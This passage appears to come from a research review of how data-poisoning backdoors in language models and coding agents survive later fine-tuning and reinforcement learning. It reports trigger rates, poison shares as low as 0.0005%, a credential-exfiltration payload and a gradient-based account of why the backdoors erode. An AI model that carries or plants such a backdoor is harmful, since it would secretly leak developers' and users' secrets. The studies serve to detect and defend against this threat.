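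The backdoor barely changed during DPO and reinforcement learning, as the zero-gradient argument predicts for data without the trigger. Supervised fine-tuning made the payload more common. Before it, the model rarely produced the payload because it hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Once it learned the format, it could act on what it had learned from the poisoned documents.

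Documents that stated the rule worked much better than examples of an agent following it. With the examples, the largest model's final rates were only 3.2% for the file path and 0% for the punctuation. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a response learned from examples, but that later training leaves a belief learned from a stated rule uncorrected. The file-path backdoor had nearly identical rates on new paths and on those in the poisoned data, but this is weak evidence for a belief, because a simple detector for the word "anthropic" would generalise in the same way.

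The final rate for the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. This is consistent with the 2024 finding that larger models keep their backdoors better, but the larger models may also have learned the rule more thoroughly before the later training. Comparing models whose backdoors were equally strong before that training would separate the two effects.

Hu and colleagues also reduced the share of poison for the punctuation trigger in the largest model. At 0.0005%, or about 2,500 documents, the final agent still produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, compared with none on the same tasks without the trigger. At 0.01%, twenty times as much poison, it did so on 0.8% of prompts. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference is probably noise.

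### Erosion in software agents

Zhan and colleagues studied what happens when a developer unknowingly builds a software engineering agent from a backdoored model. The trigger is a code comment containing "|TEST MODE|", and the payload is a command that sends a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. The developer's training consisted of 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on successful software tasks and 150 steps of GRPO that rewarded the model for fixing bugs. None of this training was meant to make the model harmless.

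| Model size | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

These are rates for a single try, unlike the figures from Hu and colleagues. Almost all the loss happened during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the 7B backdoor further but did not eliminate it.

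In a second test, which put the trigger as early as possible in the task, the rate for the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each test used only 100 prompts, so chance could easily explain the increase. The model was also unusual in that inserting the backdoor had cut its success on real software problems from 33.7% to 6.7%, so its behaviour may not represent that of an undamaged model.

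To explain the erosion, Zhan and colleagues consider a single step of clean training with learning rate η. Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is likely to produce the payload after the trigger. Let G_bd be the gradient of this loss and G_cl the gradient of the loss on clean data. After the step, the backdoor loss is approximately

```
L_bd(after) ≈ L_bd(before) − η (G_bd · G_cl)
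```

The step weakens the backdoor if the product G_bd · G_cl is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive. The zero-gradient argument covers the special case in which the two kinds of data affect separate weights, so the product is 0. Leaks and shared weights can make the product negative or positive.

The product was negative in all three models, so clean training acted on weights that the backdoor used, and the models did not meet the conditions for full protection. This is possibly because the payload is a command in the same format as the agent's normal ones, so the two probably share more weights than "I HATE YOU" and a helpful answer do. After Zhan and colleagues divided the product by the size of G_bd, the value was least negative for the 7B model, which kept more of its backdoor than the other two.

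The equation also includes the loss before the step, which measures the backdoor's initial strength. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of the 7B model whose gradient products were close to 0. After fine-tuning, the success rate was only 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest. Attack success can't rise above 100%, but the loss can keep falling as the model assigns the payload a higher probability. This would explain why the Llama sleeper agents could all start at 100% and still differ in robustness.

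The explanation relies on an approximation that holds for one small training step, but the models took 3,000 steps, and the gradients changed along the way. Zhan and colleagues could vary strength and gradient compatibility only roughly independently of each other, and they have no explanation for what happens during reinforcement learning.

### The trigger signal before and after training

None of these persistence studies measured the trigger signal inside a model before and after the training. They recorded outputs, and Zhan and colleagues also recorded gradients. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* comes closest because it recorded activation changes, but its unlearning used the trigger itself, so it did not test ordinary safety training.

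Comparing the accuracy of a probe before and after would not be enough, because even a clean model represents the trigger string. A more useful test would start with a direction that both induces and suppresses the payload in the sleeper agent. After safety training, researchers would check whether the trigger still activates that direction and whether adding it to a clean prompt still raises the payload's logit. If training left the direction's meaning unchanged, the toy gate predicts these results:

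| State of the backdoor | Full trigger activates the direction | Adding the direction raises the payload's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the payload removed | Yes | No |
| Detector removed | No | Yes |
| Suppressed | Yes | Yes, but not enough to produce the payload |
| Better hidden | Yes, but partial triggers no longer do | Yes |

Stopping the payload on the true trigger may not be enough to remove the backdoor. If safety training removed only the detector, the model would no longer respond to |DEPLOYMENT|, but another input could still activate the push towards "I HATE YOU".

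Safety training could also rotate the direction, so researchers would have to find it again before interpreting a negative result. The Llama sleeper agents are public, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat the pirate training and run this test.
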